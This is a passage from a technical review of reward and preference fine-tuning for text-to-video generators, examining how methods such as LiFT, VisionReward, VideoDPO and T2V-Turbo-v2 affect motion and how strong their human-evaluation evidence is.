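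The rewards also made the clips less smooth. Compared with the student trained without rewards, VBench's motion smoothness score fell from 98.84% to 97.34% for VideoCrafter2 and from 98.00% to 95.64% for ModelScope, so the average interpolation error more than doubled in both cases. Part of the drop is due to increased movement. The final clips are still about as smooth as the base models', with differences of only 0.39 and 0.15 points. But the tuned VideoCrafter2 also scores almost a point lower than the original on VBench's flicker measure, and nobody asked viewers about flicker.

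In DOLLAR, the effect of the reward on motion depends on the kind of distillation around it. The base model has a dynamic degree of 99.44%, and its four-step students score as follows:

| Distillation | No reward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational score distillation alone | 58.61% | 85.56% | 94.44% |
| With consistency distillation added | 90.28% | 81.67% | 75.83% |

The same two rewards raise motion in the first row and lower it in the second. Both rewards score single frames, so either change is a side effect. As motion falls in the second row, subject consistency rises from 86.37% to 92.57% with HPSv2 and to 93.77% with PickScore. The number of generation steps also affects motion. Students trained by variational score distillation without any reward to generate in one, two and four steps have dynamic degrees of 86.39%, 93.33% and 58.61%, a difference of up to 35 points.

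The human test that isolates DOLLAR's reward used student models from the first row, where HPSv2 raised motion. The finished DOLLAR models are in the second row, where motion fell. A preference in that test is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward helps the finished models.

### Motion guidance in T2V-Turbo-v2

*T2V-Turbo-v2* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2024) targets motion more directly than its predecessor, T2V-Turbo. It again distills VideoCrafter2, this time for 16-step generation, and uses HPSv2.1, CLIP and InternVideo2 as rewards. It also adds motion guidance, which is not a reward and enters the distillation through the base model.

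Guidance uses temporal attention, the part of the network in which each location in a frame draws on the same location in other frames. The pattern of these links gives a rough description of how things move. For each training clip, the program measures how far the pattern in the partly denoised video is from the pattern in the real clip:

energy = ‖ mask × (attention in the real clip − attention in the partly denoised video) ‖²

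The mask keeps only the strongest link at each location. The gradient of this energy shifts the base model's denoising step towards the movement in the real clip, and the student learns to reproduce the shifted step. The shift applies only in the first half of the denoising process, when the broad movement forms. Because this calculation takes a lot of computation, the program does it once, before training. After training, the student generates video without a reference clip.

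Guidance raised dynamic degree from 61.39% to 90.00%, while motion smoothness stayed at about 97%. Scores for human actions and for matching movements to the right objects rose less. Both versions use the same rewards, so the gain comes from the guidance. This suggests that training explicitly for more movement works better than relying on a preference reward to produce it.

It is unknown whether people like the extra movement. Li and colleagues state that the work involved no human subjects, so no viewer compared the clips with and without guidance. VBench's total score, which they describe as reflecting "overall human preference", is a weighted sum of automatic measures. The abstract gives this total as 85.13, but in the results 85.13 is the score for visual quality alone and the total is 83.52.

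Dynamic degree is one of seven parts of the quality score and has half the weight of each of the others, so its jump to 90.00% adds about 2.2 points by itself. The quality score rose by only 1.05 points, so the other six parts, which cover consistency, flicker, smoothness and picture quality, must together have declined. The guided model still scores higher under VBench's weights, but viewers might have weighed the added motion against that decline differently.

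### Over-optimisation

A high dynamic degree can be a symptom of over-optimisation. Ding and colleagues tested this by using VBench's dynamic degree as the reward. The score rose as high as 0.97, against an average of 0.75 for real training clips, but the videos filled with drifting noise. A program that estimates motion from changing pixels can count such noise as movement, so a higher dynamic degree is an improvement only if the clips stay free of it.

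They found that over-optimisation sometimes set in within a few hundred training steps, which they attribute to the small batches that video training allows. Reducing the learning rate slowed training considerably without solving the problem. They suggest stopping early, choosing among saved versions of the model, and keeping the student closer to the base model.

In DOLLAR, tuning with only PickScore and variational score distillation raised VBench's automatic quality score on short prompts from 80.75 to 82.64, but the share of clips that showed the requested object fell from 93.12% to 57.34%. With HPSv2, that share barely fell, to 92.67%. A study with a single question about visual quality could easily have missed the missing objects in the PickScore clips.

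Distillation offers some protection against over-optimising the rewards. When Li and colleagues trained T2V-Turbo-v2 with the consistency loss on one set of videos and the rewards on another, the colours became distorted. They concluded that the consistency loss prevents over-optimisation, so they applied it to both sets.

The effect of a reward also depends on the training videos. In T2V-Turbo, HPSv2.1 alone raised the VBench total for VideoCrafter2's student from 73.97 to 80.42. In T2V-Turbo-v2, which used guidance and partly different training videos, HPSv2.1 alone raised the total only from 79.02 to 79.07. It reached 83.52 only with all three rewards combined.

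### Verdicts

There is not enough information to decide about VADER. Viewers preferred its picture quality by a margin too large to be luck with any plausible number of prompts, but the 2024 paper measures neither the amount of motion nor temporal artefacts.

T2V-Turbo's gain partly holds up if its lead over the student trained without rewards is larger than sampling error. A win rate of 54% would be large enough, assuming one rating for each of the 700 prompts and no ties. Dynamic degree held steady or rose relative to both base models. The evidence on artefacts is mixed and comes entirely from automatic metrics, so it can't fully confirm the gain.

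T2V-Turbo-v2 does not report a gain in human evaluation. Its motion scores make it a good candidate for a viewer study, with separate questions about the amount of motion and how natural it looks.

The PickScore version of DOLLAR fails because viewers preferred the base model, although that comparison doesn't show whether the reward or the distillation caused this. There is not enough information to judge the HPSv2 version, because nobody can calculate an interval around its win rates without the number of ratings.

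## LiFT, VideoRM and object-interaction training: feedback from people and from models

Most of the rewards used in the earlier methods score still frames. Three projects from 2024 instead collected judgements of generated video. *LiFT* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from students. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from GPT-4V, a language model that also reads images. *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta and colleagues, 2024) used a similar model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check whether a clip shows a requested action, such as a bottle falling off a table. All three projects then had people judge clips from the tuned generator.

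### Who rated the clips, and on what

LiFT's ten annotators were undergraduate and graduate students, some of whom later became co-authors of the paper. They rated each clip good, normal or bad on three dimensions and wrote down their reasons. Semantic consistency covers how well the clip matches its caption, and video fidelity covers sharpness, realism and visual faults. Motion smoothness means fluid movement and the "absence of jittering, abrupt movements, or frame discontinuities". LiFT used about 9,000 of the roughly 10,000 annotations to train LiFT-Critic, a vision-language model that predicts the ratings and explains them, and kept the rest as a test set.

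A model helped produce the final labels. Wang and colleagues trained a first model on half of the data and had it rate the other half, and annotators settled the cases where the model disagreed with the original rating. The finished model also rated samples they had discarded at the start, and they added some of those ratings to the dataset.

Wu and colleagues built their dataset, VideoPrefer, from 14,000 prompts with four clips each. GPT-4V scored each clip from sampled frames, giving one to five points for following the prompt and one to five for quality. These scores yielded 135,000 preferences. The quality score combines temporal consistency, "dynamic quality" and aesthetics, so GPT-4V was at least instructed to consider movement.

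One published example shows how much the movement counted. The prompt asks for a man typing while a cat watches:

| Clip | Prompt score | Quality score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and cat almost motionless | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Hands typing, man out of view | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Typing, but the laptop deforms and objects vanish | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-4V took points off the first clip for its lack of movement. But the reward model learns from the average score, which is the same for the motionless clip as for the best moving one, and lower for the faulty one. A single example can't show how often this happens in the dataset.

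The reward model, VideoRM, is HPSv2 with added layers that relate the frames to one another. One version was trained only on GPT-4V's preferences, while the final version was also trained on three human-labelled datasets.

Furuta and colleagues showed Gemini the prompt and eight frames, then asked it for a single word, accept or reject. They had first asked it to choose between two clips, but it picked a real video over a generated one only 62.5% of the time. When it judged clips one at a time, the figure was 90.3%.

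### Testing the judge and testing the generator

Each project compared its automatic judge with human judgments and also tested the generator it had tuned. The generator may still do poorly even if the judge agrees well with people.

The larger version of LiFT-Critic agreed with 93.6% of held-out test labels, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o. The test labels went through the same correction process as the training labels, which involved an earlier version of the critic, so the 93.6% figure probably overstates agreement with new raters. *DenseDPO* later tested the critic as a preference labeller. VideoRM picked the clip that people preferred in 67.5% of pairs, averaged over three human-labelled datasets, compared with 59.3% for HPSv2.

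Wu and colleagues also ran a human study of how well VideoRM selects clips. They generated 32 clips for each of 200 prompts with the untuned ModelScope model and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring ones. Five annotators compared the selections, and VideoRM's won 65% of the time against HPSv2's. All the clips came from the same untuned model, so this result does not measure a gain from reward fine-tuning.

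Selecting from 32 clips can only return something the base model already makes, whereas tuning changes what the model makes and may lead it towards clips that the reward model scores wrongly. Furuta and colleagues saw this when they used HPSv2 scores to label pairs for DPO. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but Gemini accepted far fewer of the clips. The tuned model made the frames darker without improving the movement.

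### What viewers compared

The human studies of the tuned generators differ in almost every respect:

| | LiFT | VideoRM | Object interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | CogVideoX-2B | ModelScope | Model trained for the study |
| Rivals | Base model; CogVideoX-5B | Base model; InstructVideo; other tuned versions | Base model; other tuned versions |
| Answer | Better clip or tie | Better clip or tie | Accept or reject each clip |
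| Prompts | 120 | 100 | 160 |
| Raters | Six votes per pair | Five annotators | Not stated |

In the VideoRM study, Wu and colleagues tuned ModelScope with two reward-gradient methods, InstructVideo's and a version of DRaFT, using each once with VideoRM and once with HPSv2. This separates the effect of the reward from that of the training method. They report that annotators preferred the clips from VideoRM-tuned models to those from HPSv2-tuned models with both methods, and preferred the DRaFT model tuned with VideoRM to the base model.

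The win rates appear only in a chart, without error bars. If the five annotators' votes on each prompt count as one result and there are no ties, the tuned model must win on at least 60 of the 100 prompts for the 95% confidence interval to stay above 50%. Annotators gave one overall verdict on each pair. The published paper and appendix contain no measure of the amount of motion in the tuned clips and no separate check for flicker or deformation.

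LiFT's viewers appear to have judged the same three dimensions as the annotators, since the appendix compares the critic's rankings with human results on all three. Wang and colleagues also publish their results as a chart. They count three votes out of six as a majority, but that is only half, so both models can reach it on the same prompt. If two models were equally good and viewers picked at random without ties, each model would get at least three votes on about 66% of prompts.

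A high share for LiFT therefore means little without the rival's share for comparison. With 120 prompts, a lead of about 18 percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance, regardless of the number of ties.

### Smooth motion and little motion

LiFT's question about smoothness is a reasonable check for temporal artefacts, because raters who follow the definition should mark down clips that jitter, jump or drop frames. Objects that change shape also count against a clip, under video fidelity. But a clip of a person standing still can be smooth too, so the answers can't show whether tuning reduced the amount of motion.

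The same weakness carries over into training. LiFT uses reward-weighted training, in which a good rating counts 0.9, a normal one 0.2 and a bad one 0.05, and the clip's weight is the average over the three dimensions. Suppose a prompt asks for a man vaulting a fence:

| Clip | Semantic consistency | Motion smoothness | Video fidelity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He stands beside the fence, sharp and steady | Bad | Good | Good | 0.62 |
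| He vaults it, with slight jitter and blur | Good | Normal | Normal | 0.43 |

The clip without the requested action matters more. Training also used about 20,000 real videos alongside 40,000 generated ones, and the real videos may have helped preserve movement. When Wang and colleagues left them out, the automatic scores for consistency and flicker fell.

VBench's dynamic degree gives some reassurance about the finished model:

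| Model | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Temporal flickering (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B (base model) | 60.22 | 97.86 | 96.94 |
| Tuned with the 13B critic | 61.89 | 98.17 | 98.10 |
| Tuned with the 40B critic | 62.85 | 98.33 | 98.20 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 62.78 | 97.81 | 97.19 |

Smoothness rose without an increase in static clips. The gain of 2.63 points in VBench's dynamic degree is small, and ruling out chance would take roughly 2,600 independent clips per model, so it is safer to say that motion held steady. VideoScore, a separate model trained on human ratings, also scored the tuned clips higher on dynamic degree, at 2.96 against 2.65. Neither score comes from viewers, and VBench's score can miss a general slowing of motion.

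Wang and colleagues also applied their method to T2V-Turbo, where dynamic degree rose from 56.67 to 68.44 and smoothness from 97.16 to 98.01. This suggests the result isn't limited to CogVideoX, although no viewers judged those clips.

### The comparison with a larger model

The LiFT paper emphasises that the tuned CogVideoX-2B beats CogVideoX-5B, a larger model from the same family, on all 16 VBench scores. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 0.07 points in dynamic degree, or seven clips in 10,000, and 0.04 points in human action. With the smaller critic, the tuned model falls behind CogVideoX-5B on both of these measures.

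The comparison may interest someone choosing between a small tuned model and a large untuned one. It is much weaker evidence of the reward's effect, because the two models already differed before tuning. Viewers did not compare the untuned 2B model with the 5B model, so the study has no human measure of that initial difference.

The comparison with the untuned 2B model is more informative, but it also includes the effect of the extra training on real footage. A model trained on the same 60,000 videos with equal weights would separate that effect from the effect of the weighting, but the March 2025 version of the paper and its appendix don't include such a model.

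### Judging whether the action took place

Furuta and colleagues targeted movement directly, using 160 prompts in five groups: taking objects out of something, handling several objects, folding or tearing soft materials, moving things in a given direction, and making things fall. They trained on 120 of the prompts and held out 40 for testing.

The object-interaction study used its own base model, trained on 160,000 clips from Something-Something-V2, a dataset of people handling everyday objects. The model receives the first frame as well as the prompt. Open models such as VideoCrafter and CogVideoX-2B often produced static scenes for these prompts, and early attempts to tune open models gave no strong improvement. Both training methods, reward-weighted training and DPO, learn from the base model's own clips, so at least a few of those clips must show the requested action, such as a bottle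 falling.

Human raters followed the same instruction as Gemini, which was to accept a video if it "completes the task" and is consistent and free of glitches. These are the shares of clips they accepted, with Gemini's own figures kept in a separate column:

| Model | People, all prompts | People, unseen prompts | Gemini, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.38% | 18.13% | 52.66% |
| Further training without a reward | 21.09% | 13.44% | 53.83% |
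| Reward-weighted, optical flow | 24.06% | 10.00% | 55.86% |
| Reward-weighted, Gemini | 31.09% | 23.44% | 56.41% |
| DPO, optical flow | 26.17% | 24.06% | 54.06% |
| DPO, Gemini | 34.06% | 28.13% | 56.17% |

People accepted far fewer videos than Gemini did. DPO with Gemini's feedback raised human acceptance by 14.7 points and Gemini's by 3.5. Further training without a reward raised human acceptance by less than two points, so extra training alone doesn't explain DPO's gain.

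The percentages are consistent with 1,280 clips per model, eight for each prompt. If the clips were independent, the 95% interval for DPO's gain would be 11 to 18 points. Treating the eight clips from each prompt as a single observation widens it to 5 to 24 points, which still excludes zero. On the 40 unseen prompts, DPO's gain was 10 points, with a 95% interval of −8 to 28 when clips are grouped by prompt. Reward-weighted training gained only 5.3 points on those prompts, and its interval includes zero even if the clips are treated as independent.

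Two choices may have made the results look somewhat better. The group averaged over the top eight of 32 clips generated per prompt, so the acceptance rates probably describe better-than-average clips. The group also reported the best of each tuned model's last five checkpoints.

The question does lead raters to reject many clips in which little moves. If the prompt is "pushing a bottle so that it falls off the table" and the bottle doesn't move, a rater has to reject the clip, however sharp and steady it looks. The same clip would pass on LiFT's question about smoothness.

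The single verdict still doesn't measure how much motion a video contains. A bottle that tips over slowly passes, as does one that flies off the table, so a tuned model could complete more actions while producing less motion overall. A few prompts, such as "showing that clip box is empty", need hardly any movement. The verdict also counts missing actions and visible glitches together, so the published rates don't show which became rarer.

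Optical flow, the estimate of movement that VBench uses to calculate dynamic degree, had no statistically significant correlation with human acceptance across the 160 prompts (−0.107). Using it as the reward in reward-weighted training cut acceptance on unseen prompts from 18.13% to 10.00%. Gemini's verdicts correlated well with human verdicts across 12 models (0.746) but poorly from prompt to prompt (0.231). The April 2026 revision and its appendix do not report dynamic degree for the models tuned on Gemini's feedback.

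### Verdicts

LiFT's gain over CogVideoX-2B partly holds if its share of three-vote prompts is at least 18 points higher than the base model's. Automatic measures of motion stayed steady, and the scores for flicker and smoothness improved, but no one asked viewers how much motion they saw.

There is not enough information to judge the generator tuned with VideoRM. VideoRM's better agreement with human preferences is a result about the reward model, and the study of the tuned clips did not assess the amount of motion or temporal artefacts.

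The evidence partly supports the gain that Furuta and colleagues report for Gemini's feedback. The gain across the 160 prompts is larger than chance would explain, and raters accepted a clip only if the action took place without glitches. The evidence is weaker for unseen prompts and comes from one specialised model. On other prompts from the same dataset, FVD, a standard measure of distance from real video, rose from 10.78 to 11.98 after DPO and to 13.63 after reward-weighted training, which suggests a small loss of general realism.

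## VisionReward and VideoDPO: preference gains and measured motion

Two more projects from December 2024 tuned generators with DPO, using an automatic score to choose the better clip in each training pair. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained that score on human judgements of video and had viewers compare the tuned model's clips with those of rival models. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind VideoReward, combined existing automatic scores. Both groups published motion scores from before and after tuning, and at least one tuned model in each paper appears to produce less motion afterwards.

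### Sixty-four questions and their weights

VisionReward judges a video with 64 yes-or-no questions in nine dimensions, which include alignment with the prompt, stability, preservation of shapes, and dynamics. A specialised company trained annotators to label about 33,000 clips, of which 30,000 came from three video generators and 3,000 were real. The annotators chose from graded options, which for object motion run from "static" to "highly dynamic". Each step up the scale corresponds to one question, so a clip rated "dynamic" gets a yes for "not static", "not minimal" and "dynamic", and a no for "highly dynamic".

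A vision-language model then learns to answer the questions for new clips, and the reward is a weighted sum of its answers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Each x is 1 for a yes. A no is −1 in the preprint and 0 in the conference version, *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of clips that people had compared gives the weights that best predict the winner from the difference between the two clips' answers, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.

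The regression gave some questions negative weights, although a yes was meant to indicate better quality on every question. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the questions. Their program sets the negative weights to zero and refits until the weights converge, so a yes can never lower a clip's score.

Adding up the published weights shows how much each group of questions can contribute:

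| Questions about | Sum of weights | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 2.348 | 37% |
| Preservation of shapes | 0.864 | 14% |
| Realism of movement | 0.439 | 7% |
| Stability of image quality | 0.269 | 4% |
| Amount of camera motion | 0.164 | 3% |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.026 | 0.4% |
| Amount of object motion | 0 | 0% |

All four questions about the amount of object motion have zero weight. If a prompt asks for a running dog and the dog stands still, the clip can lose points for not matching the prompt, but not for the missing motion itself. It may gain points for a steady picture and an unchanging shape. This probably helps explain why VisionReward favoured frozen clips over the moving originals in the *DenseDPO* test.

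Xu and colleagues report that VisionReward predicts human choices better than two other reward models. On 1,000 pairs of six-second clips, with ties excluded, it agreed with people 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for HPSv2 and 54.9% for VideoScore.

### Requiring agreement across dimensions

A clip can get a higher total score than another because it is much sharper, even though it follows the prompt less well. Training on that pair with DPO would teach the generator to make sharper clips but also to follow prompts less well. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues use a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension. They call this method multi-dimensional preference optimisation.

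To train the model that viewers later judged, VisionReward generated four clips with CogVideoX-2B for each of about 22,000 prompts. Its rule for selecting preference pairs left about 9,400 usable pairs. Training ran for around 500 steps, and VisionReward kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out data.

Dynamics is one of the nine dimensions, so a clip with a lower dynamics score can't be the winner. But with these weights, the dynamics score measures only camera motion. A clip can therefore win even if the dog runs more slowly than in the losing clip, or doesn't run at all, as long as the clip doesn't score lower on any dimension.

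### What the 31.6% compares

According to the VisionReward abstract, models tuned with VisionReward have a pairwise win rate "31.6% higher" than models tuned with VideoScore. This figure compares two tuned versions of CogVideoX-2B, one trained on pairs chosen by VisionReward and the other on pairs chosen by VideoScore, so it does not measure the gain over the base model. Viewers also compared the VisionReward version with the untuned model, but that result appears only in a chart.

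In the preprint, Xu and colleagues describe viewers watching two videos and choosing the better one or declaring a tie. They add in the conference version that five annotators judged the samples. The prompts came from MonetBench, a set of 1,000 prompts that a language model wrote for the project, with a condensed version of 500. They do not report in the preprint, its appendix or the conference paper how many of these prompts the study used or how they counted ties in the win rate.

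The meaning of "31.6% higher" is also uncertain. The same abstract claims that VisionReward beats VideoScore by 17.2% in accuracy, which is the difference between 72.1% and 54.9%, so the 31.6% is probably a gap in percentage points too. It could instead be a ratio. Without ties, the two readings give quite different results:

| Reading of "31.6% higher" | VisionReward version wins | Prompts needed to exclude 50% |
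|---|---|---|
| 31.6 percentage points more than its rival | 65.8% | 35 |
| 1.316 times its rival's share | 56.8% | 204 |

If viewers saw clips for all 1,000 prompts, or for the condensed set of 500, the lead would be larger than expected by chance under either interpretation. With 100 prompts, that would be true only under the first interpretation. Xu and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but don't name a test.

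The 31.6% also depends on the comparison model, CogVideoX-2B tuned with VideoScore. By VisionReward's own scores, that tuning made CogVideoX-2B slightly worse. Its stability score fell from 0.272 to 0.242 and its score for preserving shapes from 0.584 to 0.557. Of the four VBench scores that Xu and colleagues report, two rose slightly and two fell. If viewers also found the VideoScore version worse than the base model, part of the 31.6% reflects that decline, and VisionReward's gain over the base model is smaller.

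Viewers gave one overall verdict on each pair and did not separately rate flicker, deformation or the amount of motion.

### Motion in CogVideoX

Xu and colleagues scored the tuned models with VisionReward itself on MonetBench. The preprint covers two sizes of CogVideoX. Viewers judged only the 2B model, while the 5B model served to test the rule for choosing pairs:

| Model and training | Dynamics | Preservation of shapes |
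|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, untuned | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| DPO with VideoScore | 0.046 | 0.557 |
| DPO with VisionReward and the rule | 0.036 | 0.661 |
| CogVideoX-5B, untuned | 0.053 | 0.653 |
| DPO with VisionReward | 0.034 | 0.741 |
| DPO with VisionReward and the rule | 0.042 | 0.721 |
| MaPO | 0.052 | 0.645 |
| MaPO with the rule | 0.055 | 0.649 |

On the 5B model, ordinary DPO, the baseline, reduced motion the most. The rule for choosing pairs cut that loss from 0.019 to 0.011. In the ordinary DPO run, 1,456 of the 5,270 training pairs broke the rule, so some of them may have trained the model to keep the camera still. MaPO, another method of training on preference pairs, barely changed motion or the other scores. Its overall reward was 4.295 without the rule and 4.321 with it, compared with 4.303 for the untuned model.

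The model that viewers judged lost motion on this measure, from 0.047 to 0.036, while the VideoScore version lost almost none. The main text of the conference version keeps the motion scores for the 5B model but omits those for the 2B model. Xu and colleagues present the 5B result as a better trade-off that avoids "excessively slow dynamic changes". That description is fair in comparison with ordinary DPO, but both DPO versions produced videos with less motion than the untuned model.

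The size of the loss depends on whether a "no" answer counts as 0 or −1. If it counts as 0, dynamics on the 5B model fell by 36% with ordinary DPO and by 21% with the rule. If it counts as −1, zero is the midpoint of the scale, and the weighted share of "yes" answers fell by only 9% and 5%, respectively. The range of the scores suggests that Xu and colleagues used the published weights here. If they did, the whole change concerns the camera, and a tuned model could get the same score as before even if the people and animals in its videos moved half as much.

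The VBench results don't show how much the videos move either, because the four reported scores cover human actions, scenes, multiple objects and visual style, but not dynamic degree.

### Do viewers dislike motion?

For each question, Xu and colleagues also report how strongly a yes correlates with human preference before any weighting. The results for motion seem to suggest that people prefer clips in which less happens:

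| A yes means that | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Object motion is highly dynamic | −0.079 | 0 |
| Object motion is dynamic | −0.024 | 0 |
| Object motion is not minimal | −0.009 | 0 |
| Object motion is not static | −0.014 | 0 |
| Camera motion is highly dynamic | −0.054 | 0.112 |
| Camera motion is not minimal | −0.061 | 0.052 |
| Movement is very smooth | 0.263 | 0.026 |
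| Movement is completely realistic | 0.338 | 0.439 |
| Shapes hold perfectly throughout | 0.300 | 0.184 |

The numbers may be negative because viewers dislike motion itself or because they dislike the faults that came with it. The annotated clips came from CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and OpenSora, and generated clips tend to have more faults when they contain more motion.

The correlations between object motion and preference are too weak to show that viewers strongly disliked motion. If they come from the 1,795 pairs used for the weights, chance could produce values up to about 0.046 in either direction. Only the correlation for highly dynamic motion lies outside that range, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in preference. Viewers were nearly indifferent to whether anything moved. Their preference for smooth movement is therefore unlikely to be mainly a preference for still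 clips, because still clips would then have done well in general.

Camera motion provides a more direct test. Its raw correlation with preference is negative, but two of the questions about it have positive weights in the regression, which controls for the answers about realism, stability and shape. If two clips are equally good in those respects, the one with more camera motion scores slightly higher. This is consistent with viewers disliking the faults that accompany camera motion rather than the motion itself. However, the weights are small, and Xu and colleagues publish no margins of error for them.

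The same test fails for object motion because one step removes negative weights. A zero may mean that viewers didn't care about object motion once its faults were accounted for, or that they still disliked it and the step removed the negative weight. Xu and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the regression without that step. A better experiment would show viewers pairs of clips that differ in the amount of object motion but are equally free of faults.

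The faults are the more likely explanation, though the role of object motion is still unsettled. Either explanation has similar consequences for tuning, because a generator can raise its VisionReward score more by keeping shapes and picture quality stable than by adding motion, and slowing the motion is an easy way to keep them stable.

### VideoDPO's combined score

Liu, Wu and their co-authors explicitly included motion in OmniScore, the score they used to rank VideoDPO's training clips. OmniScore combines seven automatic measures, most of them based on the same models as VBench. Motion smoothness, temporal flickering, subject consistency, image quality, aesthetic quality and dynamic degree each have a weight of 4, and the match between video and text has a weight of 1.

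Dynamic degree therefore makes up 16% of the total weight. The three measures on which still clips tend to score higher (smoothness, flickering and subject consistency) make up 48%, and text match makes up only 4%. Each measure's influence also depends on how much it varies among clips for the same prompt. If dynamic degree only separates static clips from moving ones, it could outweigh several small differences in consistency.

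For each of 10,000 prompts, the program generates four clips and pairs the one with the highest OmniScore with the one with the lowest. It then gives some pairs more influence in training:

pair weight = ( β / √(p_W × p_L) )^α

Here p_W and p_L are the shares of all generated clips that score close to the winner and the loser, respectively, and α and β are fixed settings. Pairs with unusual scores get more weight. With α = 1, a pair with a combined frequency of 2% gets four times the weight of one at 8%.

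These weights depend on how rare the two scores are, although *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of methods for tuning video generators, describes them as following the gap between the scores. A very good and a very bad clip usually make a rare pair, but two clips with equally rare and nearly equal scores would also get a large weight.

Weighting the pairs in DPO raised VideoCrafter2's VBench total from 80.89 to 81.93. But tuning a model on the measures that make up VBench gives it an advantage on VBench, so the rise is weak evidence of what viewers would prefer. Selecting pairs for a measure also doesn't guarantee that the measure improves. When Liu and colleagues chose pairs by subject consistency alone, the tuned model scored 94.25 on that measure, below the 97.13 it reached with pairs chosen for aesthetic quality.

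The December 2024 VideoDPO preprint and its supplement contain no human study. Liu and colleagues use HPSv2 and PickScore as "human preference metrics", but both are reward models for still images. On VideoCrafter2, HPSv2 rose from 0.258 to 0.261 and PickScore stayed at 20.65.

### An uneven baseline for VideoCrafter2

Liu and colleagues tuned three generators and report these VBench scores for motion:

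| Base model | Dynamic degree, before | After | Motion smoothness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 42.50 | 32.64 | 97.73 | 92.18 |
| T2V-Turbo | 27.78 | 29.86 | 87.27 | 88.85 |
| CogVideo | 31.25 | 38.89 | 89.64 | 88.64 |

If the scores are taken at face value, VideoDPO lowered VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree by almost ten points but caused no such drop in the other two models. The preprint also reports VBench totals for VideoCrafter2 tuned with VADER (80.59) and with ordinary training on only the winning clips (78.78). It gives no motion scores for either baseline, so readers can't tell whether these methods reduced motion more or less than VideoDPO did.

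There are good reasons to doubt the loss. The dynamic degree and VBench total for untuned VideoCrafter2 are identical to those in the *T2V-Turbo* paper. A sample of 144 clips could produce the other five values for dynamic degree, but not VideoCrafter2's 42.50%. A sample of 360 clips could produce that value and those in the *T2V-Turbo* paper. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to have taken this baseline from published results and measured the other models themselves.

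Their own measurements may also run lower than those in other papers. They report a dynamic degree of 27.78% for untuned T2V-Turbo, whereas the T2V-Turbo paper gives 49.17% for the version distilled from VideoCrafter2. Different sampling settings could explain the gap. If untuned VideoCrafter2 would have scored similarly lower in their measurements, its tuned score of 32.64% could reflect no loss, or even a gain.

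The fall in smoothness is doubtful for a similar reason. Smoothness normally rises when motion falls, but here both fell. The supplement describes a rescaled smoothness score that would turn the untuned model's 97.73 into about 93.1, close to the tuned model's 92.18. The table may therefore mix the two scales.

Even if the figures are comparable, the samples are small. If the clips are independent, the 95% interval for VideoCrafter2's loss is about 1 to 19 points, and it would be wider if several clips share a prompt. CogVideo's gain of 7.6 points has an interval of about −3 to 19, and T2V-Turbo's change amounts to three clips out of 144. A fair test would generate clips from tuned and untuned VideoCrafter2 with the same prompts and settings, and score both sets the same way.

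### Verdicts

There is not enough information to judge VisionReward's preference gain. The 31.6% figure is a lead over another tuned model, on an unknown number of prompts. The evidence on motion leans against the gain because the dynamics score fell for the model that viewers judged, but that score appears to measure only camera motion. The scores for stability and shape improved, but they come from the same reward model that chose the training pairs.

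The 2024 VideoDPO preprint reports only automatic scores, so it provides no evidence of a gain in human preference. The apparent loss of motion after tuning VideoCrafter2 is not established, because the untuned and tuned scores probably come from different measurements.

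## Flow-DPO: separate judgements of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment

VisionReward's viewers gave one verdict per pair, so their answers can't show whether a clip won on visual quality, motion quality or text alignment. Liu and colleagues collected separate human comparisons for each of the three, trained the reward model VideoReward on them, and used it to tune a generator with Flow-DPO, a version of DPO for rectified-flow models. They released the work as a preprint in January 2025 and published it at NeurIPS later that year.

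### 182,000 pairs

The prompts came from the internet and covered eight subjects, such as animals, food and vehicles. GPT-4o expanded them, and a filter removed those that were repetitive, unsafe or unrelated to motion. Twelve text-to-video models produced 108,000 clips of three to six seconds from the remaining 16,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues arranged these clips into 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two different models. Six of the models, including Kling, Luma and Gen-3, were from 2024's newer generation and supplied about 82% of the clips in the pairs.

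For each pair, three annotators chose one clip or a tie on each of the three dimensions. Another annotator settled disagreements. All the annotators received written guidelines, reference examples and training, which Zhang and colleagues had found to improve agreement about motion.

The annotators also rated single clips from one to five on the same dimensions, so the group could train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. These are the shares of new pairs, leaving out ties, on which each model agreed with people:

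| Reward model trained on | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single clips | 73.6% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| Comparisons of two clips | 77.1% | 73.5% | 71.6% |

Comparisons helped most with motion, where the gap is eight points. That is a good reason to show viewers two clips side by side when asking about motion.

### A minimum amount of motion

The guidelines define motion quality in six points:

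| Point | What annotators look for |
|---|---|
| Dynamic stability | Continuity and stability between frames |
| Dynamic reasonableness | Movement that obeys physical laws |
| Motion aesthetic quality | Harmonious movement that isn't stiff |
| Naturalness of dynamic fusion | Clear edges while things move |
| Motion clarity | Movement that is easy to identify |
| Dynamic degree | Clear movement and no still scenes |

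"Dynamic degree" here is an instruction to annotators, not the VBench or VisionReward score of the same name. It counts against a still scene but gives no credit for movement beyond a minimum. A slow clip can therefore satisfy it as fully as a fast one, and will usually be more stable. Annotators combine all six points of the motion quality definition in one answer. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues shorten that definition to "smoothness and temporal coherence", which leaves out the minimum.

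### How VideoReward scores a clip

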